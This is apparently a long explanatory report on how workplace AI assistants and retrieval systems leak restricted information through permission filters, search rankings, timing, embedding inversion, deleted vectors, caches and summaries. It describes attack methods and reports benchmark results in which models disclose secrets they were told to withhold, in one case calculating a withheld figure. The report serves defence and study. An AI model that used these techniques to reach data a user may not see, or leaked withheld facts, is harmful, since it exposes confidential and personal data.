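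A search over every file will often retrieve forbidden passages, which a post-filter is meant to remove, so the 86.1% measures how much the filter has to catch. The answer rates are more worrying because a working filter placed before the model would have prevented those leaks. In the systems tested, forbidden text evidently reached the model, either because the check came too late or because it missed some passages. Keyword matching can also miss a restricted fact that the model has paraphrased.

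Namboothiri wants permissions checked before the search, so that it considers only passages the user may see, and argues that many defences aim for this order without stating it formally.

The evidence for enforcing permissions inside the database is weaker than it first appears. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) tested two designs on 50,000 documents spread across 20 tenants. One searched embeddings in one table, looked up the other details in a second table and merged the results in application code. The other kept everything together in PostgreSQL and applied every condition in a single database query. The split design leaked data across tenants in two of 1,000 queries (0.2%), compared with none for the single-query design.

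The two leaks came from bugs the researchers simulated in the application's filter. The test shows that such bugs leak data, but it doesn't measure how often developers make them. The single query is also less safe than the paper suggests, because in the published version the developer types the tenant and permission conditions into the query and could leave them out. PostgreSQL's row-level security removes this risk by attaching the rule to the table, so the database applies it to every ordinary user's query.

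The speed results are more useful. Searching by similarity alone took about 0.9 milliseconds in both designs. With conditions on tenant and category, the single query took 0.46 milliseconds and the split design took 1.77. Filtering early can save time because there is less to search. Budigi and Sirigiri simulated the split design inside PostgreSQL and did not test a specialised vector database, so the exact ratio may be different with one.

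Their design also removes a gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's details and updating its embedding. The wait for permissions to arrive from SharePoint is far longer, and keeping everything in one database doesn't shorten it.

For very large collections, they recommend keeping only the most heavily used 10 to 30% of documents in PostgreSQL and moving older ones to a specialised vector database, where they expect little filtering. But older documents still have permissions (last year's redundancy list is still confidential), so permission checks for most of the collection would again depend on application code.

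A filter that uses permission labels also depends on those labels being correct. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a permission filter worked when every document had a correct label. When 12.5% of the labels were missing and the software treated unlabelled documents as open, the models again copied protected text verbatim in 9.4 to 12.5% of cases. Treating unlabelled documents as closed would prevent that, but some people would lose access to files they need. Filters that guess permissions from a file's text don't need labels, but they also make mistakes.

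### How a hidden file changes visible results

Keyword search gives more weight to rare words, because a word that appears in two files says more about them than one that appears in every file. A common formula for the weight, using the natural logarithm, is

log(1 + (*N* − *df* + 0.5) / (*df* + 0.5))

where *N* is the number of files in the index and *df* is the number that contain the word.

Dana has heard that the planners call the closure "Project Heron". The index holds 1,000 files, and the only one she can open that mentions herons is a notice from the walking club. If no other file contains the word, *df* is 1 and the word's weight is 6.50. If one hidden file also contains it, *df* is 2 and the weight falls to 5.99. The notice then gets a lower score, although nobody has changed it and the search never shows Dana the hidden file.

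She may not need to see the score. Suppose she searches for "heron" and two other words, each of which appears in 45 files. Another visible file contains both of those words but not "heron". If the files are the same length and use each word once, this file scores 6.18. It ranks below the walking club's notice when "heron" appears in one file, and above it when "heron" appears in two. The order of these two visible files therefore depends on whether a hidden file contains "heron".

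Post-filtering has this problem whenever the ranking uses totals for the whole collection, and so does a pre-filter that restricts the candidates but still takes *N* and *df* from the full index. Pure vector search is safer in this respect because the similarity between a question and a passage depends only on those two texts, but many assistants, including Copilot, combine it with keyword matching.

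Researchers have known about this since 2005, when Stefan Büttcher and Charles Clarke showed that ranked results could reveal whether a chosen word appeared in files the searcher could not read. In 2017 Liang Wang and colleagues applied the idea to GitHub, whose search was open even to people who had not signed in. Both attacks let an attacker test for a word they had already guessed, but not read an unknown document.

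*Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) covers attacks on PostgreSQL and two widely used search engines, Elasticsearch and OpenSearch. The attacker is a legitimate user with limited permissions who can choose queries and see the results. The attacker never bypasses the filters, which work as designed.

In the search engines, Espiritu and Cash found that scores also leak information when a query matches the beginnings of words, so an attacker can work out a hidden word letter by letter. An attacker can also test whether terms occur in the same hidden document. Depending on how the index stores text, they can sometimes recover enough short fragments to reconstruct a document approximately.

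The PostgreSQL attack measures time. Applying a row-level security rule before everything else often means reading the whole table, which is slow. PostgreSQL therefore allows some simple comparisons, such as "equal to" and "greater than", to run before the security rule when an index makes that faster. In those cases the database is post-filtering, even though the developer asked for row-level security. The total time is roughly

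time(query on the protected table) ≈ time(query on all rows) + time(security check on the matching rows)

When the database checks permissions after the search, a query that matches only a hidden row takes slightly longer than one that matches nothing, because the database has to check the row and discard it. Both queries return the same empty result. Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison used this delay to test whether a particular value existed in a hidden row.

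Espiritu and Cash test ranges of values. Each test can rule out half the remaining possibilities, so finding one number among a million takes about twenty tests, while guessing one value at a time could take a million. By combining conditions, the attacker can then learn which recovered values belong to the same row and rebuild whole records. The attacker needs to know the table's layout and rough limits on its values, but not which values are common.

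In one test, with 1,000 trials of each kind, queries that matched a hidden row took reliably longer than queries that matched nothing, even when timed by the user's computer. The security rule there required a lookup in another table, which makes each check slower and the delay easier to detect.

Vendors had mostly treated such leaks as minor. Espiritu and Cash found no evidence that GitHub changed its search after the 2017 work, and they cite documentation that mentions a timing leak but dismisses the idea that anyone could learn anything detailed from it. They conclude that post-filtering is fundamentally flawed for systems that accept flexible queries, and they describe their own mitigations as partial. PostgreSQL can close the timing leak by applying the security rule before any other condition, but queries that can no longer use an index become much slower. Text search can avoid the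 leak by computing the rarity of words only from files the user may open, or by using separate indexes. Counting words separately for every user takes a lot of computation in a large collection.

Most employees who use an assistant would struggle to carry out such attacks. They see prose instead of scores, they don't control the exact search, and the model takes seconds to write an answer, which would hide a delay of a fraction of a millisecond. Espiritu and Cash note that people who reach a database through an application can exploit only the queries the application sends. The risk is higher for analysts with direct database access and for anyone who breaks into an internal application. It may grow as assistants gain tools to write their own queries, which brings their users closer to direct access. Shared caches have a separate timing problem.

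### What refusals and titles give away

A system can hide a file's contents and still reveal that the file exists. If Dana asks about Project Heron and the assistant replies that she doesn't have permission to see that information, she learns that the project is real. Copilot did much the same in the "Project Bunny" test. A pre-filter avoids this by default because it excludes the file before the search, so the assistant gives the same answer whether or not the file exists.

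Titles need the same protection as text, because a file name like "Leeds closure, redundancy costs.xlsx" reveals the secret before anyone opens the file. An assistant that lists its sources should cite only passages that passed the permission check, and the check should also cover file names, folder paths and the number of results. If a search page reports ten matches but displays two, Dana can tell that eight are hidden.

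*Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how an assistant that queries a database of customers or orders can leak information when it asks the user to clarify a request. If several customers match a name, the assistant might list them and ask which one the user wants, revealing customers the user shouldn't know about. Ahmed recommends applying the permission policy before showing any names, and ending the request if no permitted match remains.

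Questions are harder to handle when the user is allowed to see only part of the answer. Ahmed suggests refusing, answering the permitted part with an explanation, or asking the user to narrow the question. The explanation is honest but reveals that more data exists. Silently leaving out the forbidden part would keep the secret but could badly mislead the user. If Dana's manager asks for next year's total office costs and the assistant omits the closure, the total will look complete but be wrong. Companies will probably have to choose between explanation and silence file by file. For most files, saying that something exists and naming the person who can grant access does more good than harm, but revealing that a closure plan exists would be a leak.

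Ahmed also ran a small experiment with 21 questions from users in four roles. An agent that turned questions directly into database queries broke the access policy seven times, while one that checked the policy and could refuse never broke it. The two were equally accurate on the questions both answered. The data was synthetic and both agents received the same correct interpretation of each question, so the experiment shows that the checks can work, but not how often an assistant would misunderstand who or what a user was asking about.

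### Following links across a boundary

Some assistants also search a graph that links people, places and projects to the passages that mention them. The graph helps with questions whose answers are spread across several files, but it also lets a search start in a permitted file and end in a forbidden one.

A search on Dana's question might first return the office newsletter, which she may open. The newsletter mentions the Leeds office, so the software moves to the graph's entry for the office and collects other passages linked to it, including some from the closure plan. If the assistant checked permissions only on the initial search, those passages reach the model.

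The Retrieval Pivot defence, described in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), checks authorisation at each step through the graph. Liu and colleagues report that its measure of this risk fell from 0.95 to zero on three document collections. The check should also cover the links, because a link such as "Leeds office, closes in, March" reveals the secret even without a passage attached.

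The result of zero depends on accurate labels. Liu and colleagues note that these systems remain vulnerable when 5 to 10% of document labels are randomly wrong. At that rate, a search that follows links to 20 passages would encounter one or two wrong labels on average, and a restricted file mislabeled as open can get through.

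## What can leak from embeddings, caches and deleted records?

A permission check controls what a search returns, but it doesn't protect the other copies of a file that an assistant leaves behind. The Leeds closure plan exists as a document in SharePoint, as passages and embeddings in the search index, and possibly in a cached answer and last week's backups.

### Turning an embedding back into text

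An embedding is a copy of a text in another form, so embedding a text does not anonymise it or remove the facts that identify someone. One common OpenAI model turns a passage of the closure plan into 1,536 numbers. Nobody could find the word "Leeds" by looking at them, but similar passages get similar numbers, so the numbers must encode what the passage is about. For a short passage, they also encode much of the wording.

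John Morris and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with a program called vec2text. The attacker has a stolen embedding and can use the model that produced it, which for a commercial model usually takes only an account. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, describe the method, which runs roughly like this:

1. The attacker embeds millions of public passages and trains a decoder on the results, so that it learns to write text from numbers.
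2. The decoder writes a first guess at the stolen passage, such as "the Leeds site may shut in spring".
3. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the stolen embedding.
4. A second trained model, the corrector, takes the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a better guess.
5. The attacker repeats the comparison and correction until the guesses stop getting closer.

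The method works because the attacker can measure how close each guess is without seeing the original. At its best, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token passages (about two dozen words) exactly, but it was much less exact on longer ones.

Elaasar and Lopes adapted the program to newer models from OpenAI and Mistral and tried it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's model, they recovered 47.4% of health-related questions and instructions exactly, and 24.5% of general ones. With Mistral's, they recovered 31.6% and 18.5%. These rates don't show that newer embeddings are safer than those of 2023, because the test used different texts and allowed only five rounds of correction. The rates may also slightly overstate the attack's success, because there was no control in which the decoder guessed without the embedding, and a question that starts "What are the symptoms of" is easy to finish.

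Preparing that attack took about 60 hours on five graphics processors for OpenAI's model alone. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes ZSinvert, a program that avoids most of this preparation because it needs no training on the target embedding model. An ordinary language model proposes the next word, and the program keeps the 30 partial sentences whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. It then prompts the language model for sentences similar to the best result and searches again.

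Researchers tested ZSinvert on real emails from the energy company Enron, taking about 30 seconds per email. One email, headed "Re: St. Lucie County", was about printing and a picture that was making money. The reconstruction began "Congratulations St Lucie printing" and went on to mention the picture and the money. GPT-4, acting as judge, found that more than 80% of the reconstructions leaked something, for every embedding model tested. That is a low bar, since the judge had to decide only whether a reconstruction leaked any information, and the test used just the first 32 tokens of each email. Still, a garbled reconstruction could be enough for someone looking for the words "Leeds" and "closure".

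Newer attacks require less stolen data. *ALGEN* (2025) describes an attack that succeeds with a few leaked samples, while earlier attacks needed between 100,000 and 5 million. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) reports that Zero2Text, also from 2026, needs no leaked pairs of text and embedding and no trained decoder.

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows which embedding model the system uses. Raelijohn and colleagues found a way to identify the model from outside the system. They send odd queries, such as strings of random letters, and compare the documents returned with those each candidate model would return. The attacker needs the same document collection, so the method suits systems that search public material and would be of little use against the Leeds files.

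### Who could read the vectors

Dana can't do any of this from the chat window, because the assistant never shows her an embedding. The attacker has to read the vector store itself, and could be a database administrator, an employee of the cloud host, a developer with a service key or a thief with a backup.

Such a person may not need to invert the embeddings, because many indexes, including the one in Microsoft's briefing project, store the text of each passage beside its embedding. Inversion matters most when a company keeps its documents in-house and sends only the embeddings to an outside service, believing they are harmless. Zhang and colleagues treat sharing embeddings as equivalent to sharing the documents. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving embeddings access controls and retention rules that suit the source text, which seems a reasonable minimum even though inversion recovers the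 text imperfectly.

### Deleted records that stay on disk

When asked to delete a passage, vector databases often only mark it as deleted and leave it out of search results (soft deletion), because removing it from the index would break some of the links that a search follows. The passage's embedding stays in the index file.

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 Wikipedia passages into ChromaDB, a popular vector database, and deleted 500 with the normal command. ChromaDB then returned nothing for the deleted passages, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings, practically unchanged, by reading the index file directly. The FAISS index they tested has no delete command. The evidence for Weaviate is weaker. Its disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, which suggests that the embeddings were still there, but the researchers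 couldn't read its file format.

Vec2text recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of places from the deleted embeddings of 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people. From the deleted embeddings of 1,000 invented clinical records, it recovered 49.9% of patients' surnames, but no dates of birth or medical record numbers. When given random numbers as a control, it wrote a person's name in 42% of its outputs, but none of those surnames was right, so the correct surnames from the clinical records must have come from the embeddings.

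If the planners abandon the closure and delete the plan, the assistant immediately stops finding it. But the plan's embeddings may remain in the index file until an administrator rebuilds the index, and in each backup for as long as the company keeps it. Rebuilding the index doesn't remove them from copies that somebody has already taken. Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that soft deletion may therefore fall short of European data protection law, which gives people a right to have their data erased.

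### Do the defences for stored vectors work?

Researchers usually score a defence by how closely the attacker's reconstruction matches the original. BLEU, scored from 0 to 100, measures how many sequences of one to four words in the reconstruction also occur in the original. ROUGE-L, scored from 0 to 1, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them, and compares its length with the length of the texts.

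BLEU and ROUGE-L measure overlap in wording, which is only a rough guide to whether a secret leaked. If the original is "the Leeds office will close in March", an attacker who recovers "the Leeds site will close in March" scores 49 on BLEU and 0.86 on ROUGE-L. An attacker who recovers "the Leeds office will open in March" gets the same scores, despite having the key fact wrong.

Ye, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption*, protect embeddings that a company stores with an outside host. The host receives each embedding *e* as

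*e*′ = *s* · *e* + noise

where *s* is a secret number. The company encrypts its questions in a similar way, with less noise. The noise is small enough that a passage clearly closer to the question stays closer after encryption, so the host can still rank passages. Encrypting 128 embeddings took about 15 milliseconds, on top of the 80 or so needed to compute them.

The encryption cut vec2text's BLEU score from 83 to 12. ROUGE fell only from 0.95 to 0.49, so the attack still recovered much of the vocabulary, though some of it will have been words like "the". The defence is probably weaker than it looks from the BLEU figure, because Ye and colleagues describe no attempt to undo the encryption before running the attack.

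The scaling looks easy to undo. Embeddings normally have a length of one, so an attacker can cancel *s* by shrinking each stored vector back to that length. In the tested settings, the noise is at most 7.5% as long as the scaled embedding, which leaves the original plus noise of at most about 0.003 on each of its 768 numbers. ZSinvert still worked with noise of 0.01.

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* reports an attack on encryption from the same family. The attacker holds some original embeddings paired with their encrypted versions, and solves for the transformation between them by least squares, the method used to fit a line to points. With 300 to 400 pairs, the attacker could undo the encryption well enough to reproduce 80% of the top-ten search results, and about 90% with more pairs. The experiment assumes that the attacker gets the pairs by colluding with the host, which is a strong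 assumption. But the host needs no pairs to tell permission groups apart. When each group had its own key, simple clustering sorted the stored vectors into the right groups almost perfectly, so a host that can't read the closure plan could still see how many passages the planners have.

For deleted records, Chakraborttii and colleagues propose key rotation. When someone deletes a record, the software encrypts its embedding with a standard strong cipher and destroys the key. ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap, fell from 0.207 to 0, and processing 500 embeddings took 2.5 milliseconds. The attacker's skill doesn't matter much, because the stored numbers are effectively random without the key.

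The method depends on destroying the key. The researchers point out that SQLite, a common small database, leaves deleted keys recoverable on disk, which is the same problem as soft deletion. Key rotation also can't protect a backup made before the deletion, because the index has to hold a usable embedding for as long as the passage is searchable. The researchers raise this objection to rebuilding the index, but it also applies to their own method.

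The fall from 0.207 to 0 also overstates how much text the attacker had recovered. When the researchers instead destroyed the embeddings with heavy noise, vec2text still scored about 0.073, because it kept writing fluent English, which shares some words with almost any text. It is fairer to compare 0.207 with roughly 0.07 than with 0. Even much lighter noise damaged the search, which then returned only 56% of the correct top ten results.

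A defence can look effective simply because the attack used to test it is weak. On real intensive-care notes, vec2text scored 0.009 with no defence in place, because it had been trained on ordinary web text. Anyone who used that version to test a defence on those notes would have measured almost no leakage and might have credited the defence. After further training on medical text, and when allowed to consider more alternatives, vec2text scored 0.232. Liu and colleagues argue from this case that a near-zero score is informative only if the attack works on the unprotected system. They also warn against ranking the BLEU and ROUGE-L results above on a single scale, since the experiments protected different things.

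### Copies that outlive a permission change

Permission changes, like deletions, can fail to reach a copy. For example, Microsoft's Azure indexer misses changes to inherited permissions.

A cached copy can expose data after the original is made private. In a public case from February 2025, Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI systems, found that Microsoft's general Copilot could answer questions from one of Lasso's private GitHub repositories. Lasso had briefly left the repository public by mistake, and Bing saved a copy before Lasso made it private. Anyone who visited the page then got an error, but Copilot could still read Bing's copy.

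Lasso then looked for other repositories that had been public at some point in 2024 but had since been deleted or made private. It reported that Copilot could still reach data from more than 20,000 of them, belonging to more than 16,000 organisations, including Google and Microsoft. Some of the repositories contained access keys. Microsoft rated the problem as low severity. It had stopped showing links to Bing's saved pages in December 2024, so people could no longer reach those pages through the search engine, but Copilot still could.

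Microsoft's rating is partly reasonable, because anyone could have copied the files while they were public, and the safe response to a leaked key is to replace it. But few people would have visited a repository while it was briefly public by mistake, whereas anyone could ask Copilot about it months later. A similar case inside a company would be a cost spreadsheet left in an open folder for one afternoon, long enough for the indexer to copy it.

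### A director's answer, served to Dana

A semantic cache can leak information even when the permissions contain no mistakes. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software usually embeds each new question and compares it with the embeddings of past questions. If the similarity reaches a set threshold, it returns the old answer without running the search or the model, which saves time and money. Amazon, Microsoft and other companies use such caches.

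On Monday a director asks, "What's the plan for the Leeds office next year?" The search, run with the director's permissions, finds the closure plan, and the model answers that the office will close in March. The cache stores this answer under the question's embedding. On Tuesday Dana asks what is happening with the Leeds office next year. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so their embeddings are similar enough to pass the cache's threshold, and the system returns the director's answer without checking Dana's permissions.

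The standard fix is to store each cached answer under a key that includes the asker's permissions. The software then reuses an answer only if the questions are similar and both people have the same permissions. Dana's question would match no cached answer, so the assistant would run a new search with her permissions.

The price is that the cache helps less often. Suppose 20 people ask the same question, and each is equally likely to have any one of *m* permission sets. Only the first person from each set needs a fresh answer, so the expected share of questions the cache can answer is

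1 − *m*(1 − (1 − 1/*m*)²⁰) / 20

If a cache reuses answers only between people with exactly the same permissions, and a question is asked 20 times by people spread at random across the permission sets, the expected hit rate is 95% with one set, about 56% with ten and about 9% with a hundred. In most offices the number of sets is close to the number of employees, because everyone has their own mailbox and a few files colleagues have shared with them. Requiring an exact match therefore amounts to keeping a separate cache for each person.

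A looser rule keeps more of the benefit. The software can store the list of files behind each answer and reuse the answer only for people who may open all of them. An answer about the canteen menu would then serve the whole company, while the director's answer would serve only the five planners. The software must check current permissions on every reuse, and it can still give people incomplete answers. If Dana asks first, her answer draws only on files that the director can also open, so the software could reuse it and tell the director that nothing in particular is planned for Leeds. A company could avoid that by caching only answers from material that all staff can read.

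Similarity matching also returns wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often:

share of hits that are wrong ≥ 1 − (share of questions the stored answer fits) / (share of questions that get it)

If a stored answer fits 20% of incoming questions but the similarity threshold is loose enough to serve it to 30%, at least a third of the people who receive it get the wrong answer. An attacker can cause such errors deliberately by adding odd text to a question until its embedding is close to that of a victim's question, so that the victim receives the attacker's stored answer. This worked in 86% of attempts in one study. Including permissions in the cache key limits the damage to people with the same access as the attacker.

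### When a cache returns another person's data

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw titles from other people's chat histories. This is the best-known cache leak in an AI product, and it did not involve similarity matching. OpenAI attributed it to a bug in the open-source software that connected its servers to a cache. Shared connections kept requests and replies in two ordered queues. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the queue and could go to the next request, even one from another user.

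A server change OpenAI made that morning caused a surge of cancelled requests. The bug may also have exposed payment details, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI fixed the bug and added a check that cached data belongs to the user requesting it, which catches a mismatch whatever its cause. Semantic caches are harder to protect this way because they are designed to give one person's answer to another.

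### What the speed of a reply reveals

Model providers also use prompt caches, which store the intermediate results of processing a prompt, not answers. A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes anything, so when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, reusing those results lets the reply start sooner. If a prompt that Dana has never sent before gets an unusually quick reply, someone else has probably sent the same text recently. The speed is a side channel, like a ranking score that shifts because of a hidden file, even though Dana never sees the other person's text.

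*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) measured the effect on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. When the cache already held a 1,024-token text, all 16 requests waiting behind the one that reused it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. An attacker can therefore learn whether a text is cached without timing the test message itself, by sending it among some tiny requests and counting how many processing steps those requests take.

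The attacker's advantage is the probability of saying "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of saying it when the text is not. Blind guessing gives an advantage of 0, and a perfect attack gives 1. When Sun and Xiao replayed real traffic on one machine at up to half its capacity, a single test detected texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98.

Hiding the speed of only the matching request left the advantage at 0.96 to 0.99, because the requests behind it still moved up. Random delays worked, but cutting the advantage to 0.1 on an idle machine required an average delay of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply, at least nine times the time shift the delays had to hide.

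Sun and Xiao also proved that this trade-off is unavoidable. If a provider limits an attacker's advantage to ε, a customer's benefit from text sent by *k* other accounts is at most of the order of *k* · ε. A customer who notices a speed-up from someone else's text learns that someone sent it. If the provider allows no leakage, customers gain nothing from each other's text, and only the provider saves money. The proof does not cover models whose processing time depends on the content of the text, as it can in the mixture-of-experts designs that several large models use.

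Commercial providers generally limit a prompt cache to one organisation, workspace or account. This protects companies from each other, but it doesn't protect other employees' prompts from Dana if the assistant sends everyone's prompts through a single company account.

She would still struggle to use it, because she would have to guess a long text exactly, starting from its first word, while it was still in the cache. Caches can hold text for anywhere from five minutes to a day. For a 1,024-token text on a busy machine, she would also have to send 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds. She couldn't do that through a chat window, but an engineer with direct access to the company's model server could. If HR writes its redundancy letters from a template, the engineer could test whether someone had recently asked the assistant to check a letter with a particular name in it.

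Sun and Xiao recommend a separate cache for each group of people who trust one another, and they want the software that keeps track of the groups to set the boundary. In a workplace assistant, that means dividing the prompt cache by permission set as well. A prompt cache can reuse only text that matches from the first word, so the server would process the assistant's standard instructions once for every group, even though they are identical for everyone.

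## Should a summary be as restricted as its sources?

Assistants also write new text, often before anyone has asked a question. They may summarise each document to speed up later searches. Systems that search a graph of people, places and projects often store a summary of each cluster of linked entries. Assistants may also write a recap after each meeting and a weekly briefing for each department.

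Each of these derived texts needs a permission list, and the default list does not depend on its sources. A new file in SharePoint takes its folder's permissions, so a weekly digest that draws on the closure plan will pass every check for Dana if it is saved in a folder she can open. A summary of a labelled email can lose the label in a similar way, as could have happened during the Copilot Chat fault of early 2026.

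Access control had this gap long before AI assistants. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, point out that access lists help prevent the release of information but don't control where it goes afterwards. Once someone is allowed to read a file, its owner can't control what they write down.

### Who may read a combined text

The classic answer, from military computing, is that a program may not write to any file at a lower level of secrecy than the files it is reading. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) sets out a mathematical model of a computer that holds files at several levels of secrecy. A later volume of the same work (Bell, 1974) explains why the model needs this rule as well as controls on who reads each file. Without the rule, a program could copy information from a secret file into an unclassified one. The system would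 still list the second file as unclassified, so it could no longer protect the information.

Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) extended this to any set of security classes, including classes that can't be ranked in a single order from unclassified to top secret. The result of combining two pieces of information belongs to the lowest class that both may flow into. The rule applies whatever the calculation does, so a one-line summary is as restricted as a full copy.

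With permission lists in place of secrecy levels, the rule is simple. Let R(*d*) be the set of people who may open file *d*. A summary *s* of files *d*₁ to *d*ₙ is safe if

R(*s*) ⊆ R(*d*₁) ∩ R(*d*₂) ∩ … ∩ R(*d*ₙ)

which means that only people who may open every source may read the summary. The intersection is also the widest safe audience, because anyone outside it lacks permission for at least one source.

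Suppose four people, A, B, C and D, work on office costs, and the assistant adds one source at a time to a summary:

| Source added | Who may open it | Who may read the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Staffing plan | B, C, D | B, C |
| Lease file | A, B, D | B |
| Board minutes | A, C, D | Nobody |

Each file excludes just one person, yet after four files nobody may read the result.

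Software can easily open a summary to people who aren't allowed to read all its sources. The filter in Microsoft's briefing project shows someone a passage if they match any one entry on its permission list, which is right for a passage from a single file. But if a program made a summary's list by pooling the lists of its sources, a summary of one finance file and one Leeds file would be open to everyone in finance and everyone in Leeds. The rule allows only people in both groups. The company may have no group for those people, so the software would have to store their individual IDs or check each source separately.

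Information can also flow without any copying. In Denning's example, a program sets *b* to 0 only if *a* is 0. If *b* started at another value and hasn't changed, anyone who can see *b* knows that *a* is not 0. Similarly, if an all-staff digest describes next year's plans for every office except Leeds, the omission depends on the closure plan even though the digest contains no words from it.

### Why restrictions pile up

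If everything an assistant writes inherits the restrictions of everything it has read, its output becomes steadily harder to share, an effect security researchers call label creep. As a rough illustration, suppose each file is open to a random 90% of staff, independently of the others. A summary of 20 files would be open to about 12% of staff (0.9²⁰), and a summary of 50 files to about 0.5%. Real permissions overlap much more than this, so most of the restriction usually comes from a single sensitive source. The closure plan alone would reduce the audience for a digest from 300 managers to five readers.

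Some early systems made this worse by never lowering a restriction. Denning describes mechanisms in which a file kept its old security class even after new contents replaced everything in it. Under such a rule, a shared notes page that once mentioned the closure would be permanently off-limits to most of the company.

A summary that inherits every source's restrictions is often more restricted than it needs to be. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, note that simple mechanisms restrict every output by every input, even when an output depends on only some of the inputs. A compiler can do better by tracing which variables affect which, but they show that no method can decide exactly, for every program, whether a forbidden flow will occur. A language model is even harder to trace, since any passage in its context may affect any sentence it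 writes. If a summary cites six of the 50 files the model read, the other 44 may still have influenced it.

Tightening a permission later can itself leak information. Denning warns that when a file's security class rises, people who could see it before notice that it has gone. If Dana has always been able to open the regional digest and it disappears in the week the planners add the Leeds figures, she can infer that it now contains something she isn't allowed to see.

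### Ways to keep summaries readable

One solution is to choose the audience first. The software retrieves only passages that everyone in the audience may open, and the model writes from those, so the summary is safe to share with them. Bell's 1974 model already allowed for this. A program with a high clearance could work at a lower "current" level and write files at that level, as long as it was reading nothing above it.

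Microsoft's engineers, whose briefing system filters by copied SharePoint permissions, also limited what their indexing program could read. The program starts with no access to any SharePoint site, and an administrator has to grant it each site individually. The limit matters because the program reads on behalf of many audiences, and the common shortcut is to let it read every site in the organisation. The engineers also warn that failing to work out group membership can silently expose files to too many people.

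The engineers' published filter is for one signed-in person. For a briefing to a whole department, the software could search the same permission lists using only the department's group ID, which would return only passages shared with the entire group. It would miss files that members can open through a larger group, such as all staff, unless the software included that group too. The engineers suggest running the indexing program regularly or having SharePoint trigger it when permissions change. That corrects the lists on the source passages, but the software would need to separately rewrite or withdraw any briefing the model has already written.

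Separate summaries take more work to produce and maintain. A company with 30 audiences needs up to 30 versions of each briefing, and must check them all when a source changes. Differences between versions can also leak information. If the managers' briefing has a paragraph on Leeds and the staff briefing doesn't, someone who sees both can infer that the company is withholding information about Leeds from staff.

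Another option is to store no summaries and write each one when somebody asks, using only passages that person may open. The answer then needs no permission list of its own. But the model has to read the sources again for every question, which is slower and more expensive than reading a prepared summary. The method works worst for broad questions. "What have we decided about our offices this year?" may depend on 200 documents, and a search that returns ten passages will cover few of them. This method also can't replace a briefing that goes out to a whole department, and an answer saved in a shared folder becomes a derived text again and needs its own permissions.

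The remaining option is deliberate release, where someone with authority decides that a particular text may go to a wider audience. Bell's model exempted trusted programs from the ban on writing to lower security levels, but only after someone had shown that they would not mix information from different levels. Myers and Liskov made release less centralised by keeping a separate list of readers for each owner of the source data. An owner may relax only their own list, so a text drawn from several owners' data stays restricted until they all agree.

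They illustrate this with a medical study. Researchers run patients' records through another company's statistics package, which uses a private database. The output initially carries both restrictions, so only the package's makers may read it. The package then lifts the restriction that protects its database, and the researchers can read the result. They publish it, which is acceptable if the study has enough patients that nobody can work out one person's details. The system needs to keep each party's list of permitted readers separate, because if it stored only the final audience, nobody could tell whose permission was missing.

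Releasing a summary takes people's time and judgement. A weekly digest of files from eight departments may need eight approvals per issue, and each approver has to notice what the text implies as well as what it states. Companies will therefore be tempted to have the model do this instead, by giving it the closure plan and telling it to write a version for all staff that leaves out the secret.

### Telling a model to leave something out

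*Doc-PP* (Jang, Chang and Lee, 2026) tested how well models follow such an instruction. GPT-5.2 picked out facts that a company might want to keep confidential from 90 long public documents, mostly business, financial and research reports. People checked that the cited pages and quotations matched the documents, and GPT-5.2 then filtered the list from 838 candidates to 635. For each fact, the tested model received the relevant pages and a rule such as "do not disclose the minimum frequency for penetration testing", followed by a question. In all, 443 questions asked for the secret directly, and 698 asked for a summary or overview that touched on it.

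All six models leaked more often on the summary questions. These are the rates when the models read images of the pages:

| Model | Leaked when asked directly | Leaked when asked for a summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.1% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 11.5% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.4% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.4% | 64.6% |
| Mistral Large | 45.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 75.6% | 93.5% |

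These rates are probably much higher than those for ordinary summaries, because GPT-5.2 wrote each summary question so that a correct answer had to state the secret. The question about penetration testing, for example, asked for "the specific cadence stated for these security checks", which nearly asks for the secret outright. The test therefore measures how often a model follows a request that conflicts with its instructions. GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer leaked the secret. It agreed with people 93% of the time on how complete the answers were, but Jang and colleagues report no such comparison for its verdicts on leaks.

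The comparison between columns is more informative than the rates, and it suggests that models recognise a secret more easily when the question names it. The rules described each secret without stating it, as real instructions would have to if other people could read them. One rule covered the lowest approval rating at the start of a president's third year. To obey it, a model had to recognise that the 37% in the document was that rating, and Gemini 3 Flash didn't, even when it reasoned step by step or revised its draft. Models also calculated secrets from information in separate parts of a document. Told to withhold a company's Middle East revenue, GPT-5.2 calculated it from the region's percentage in a pie chart and the total revenue in the text.

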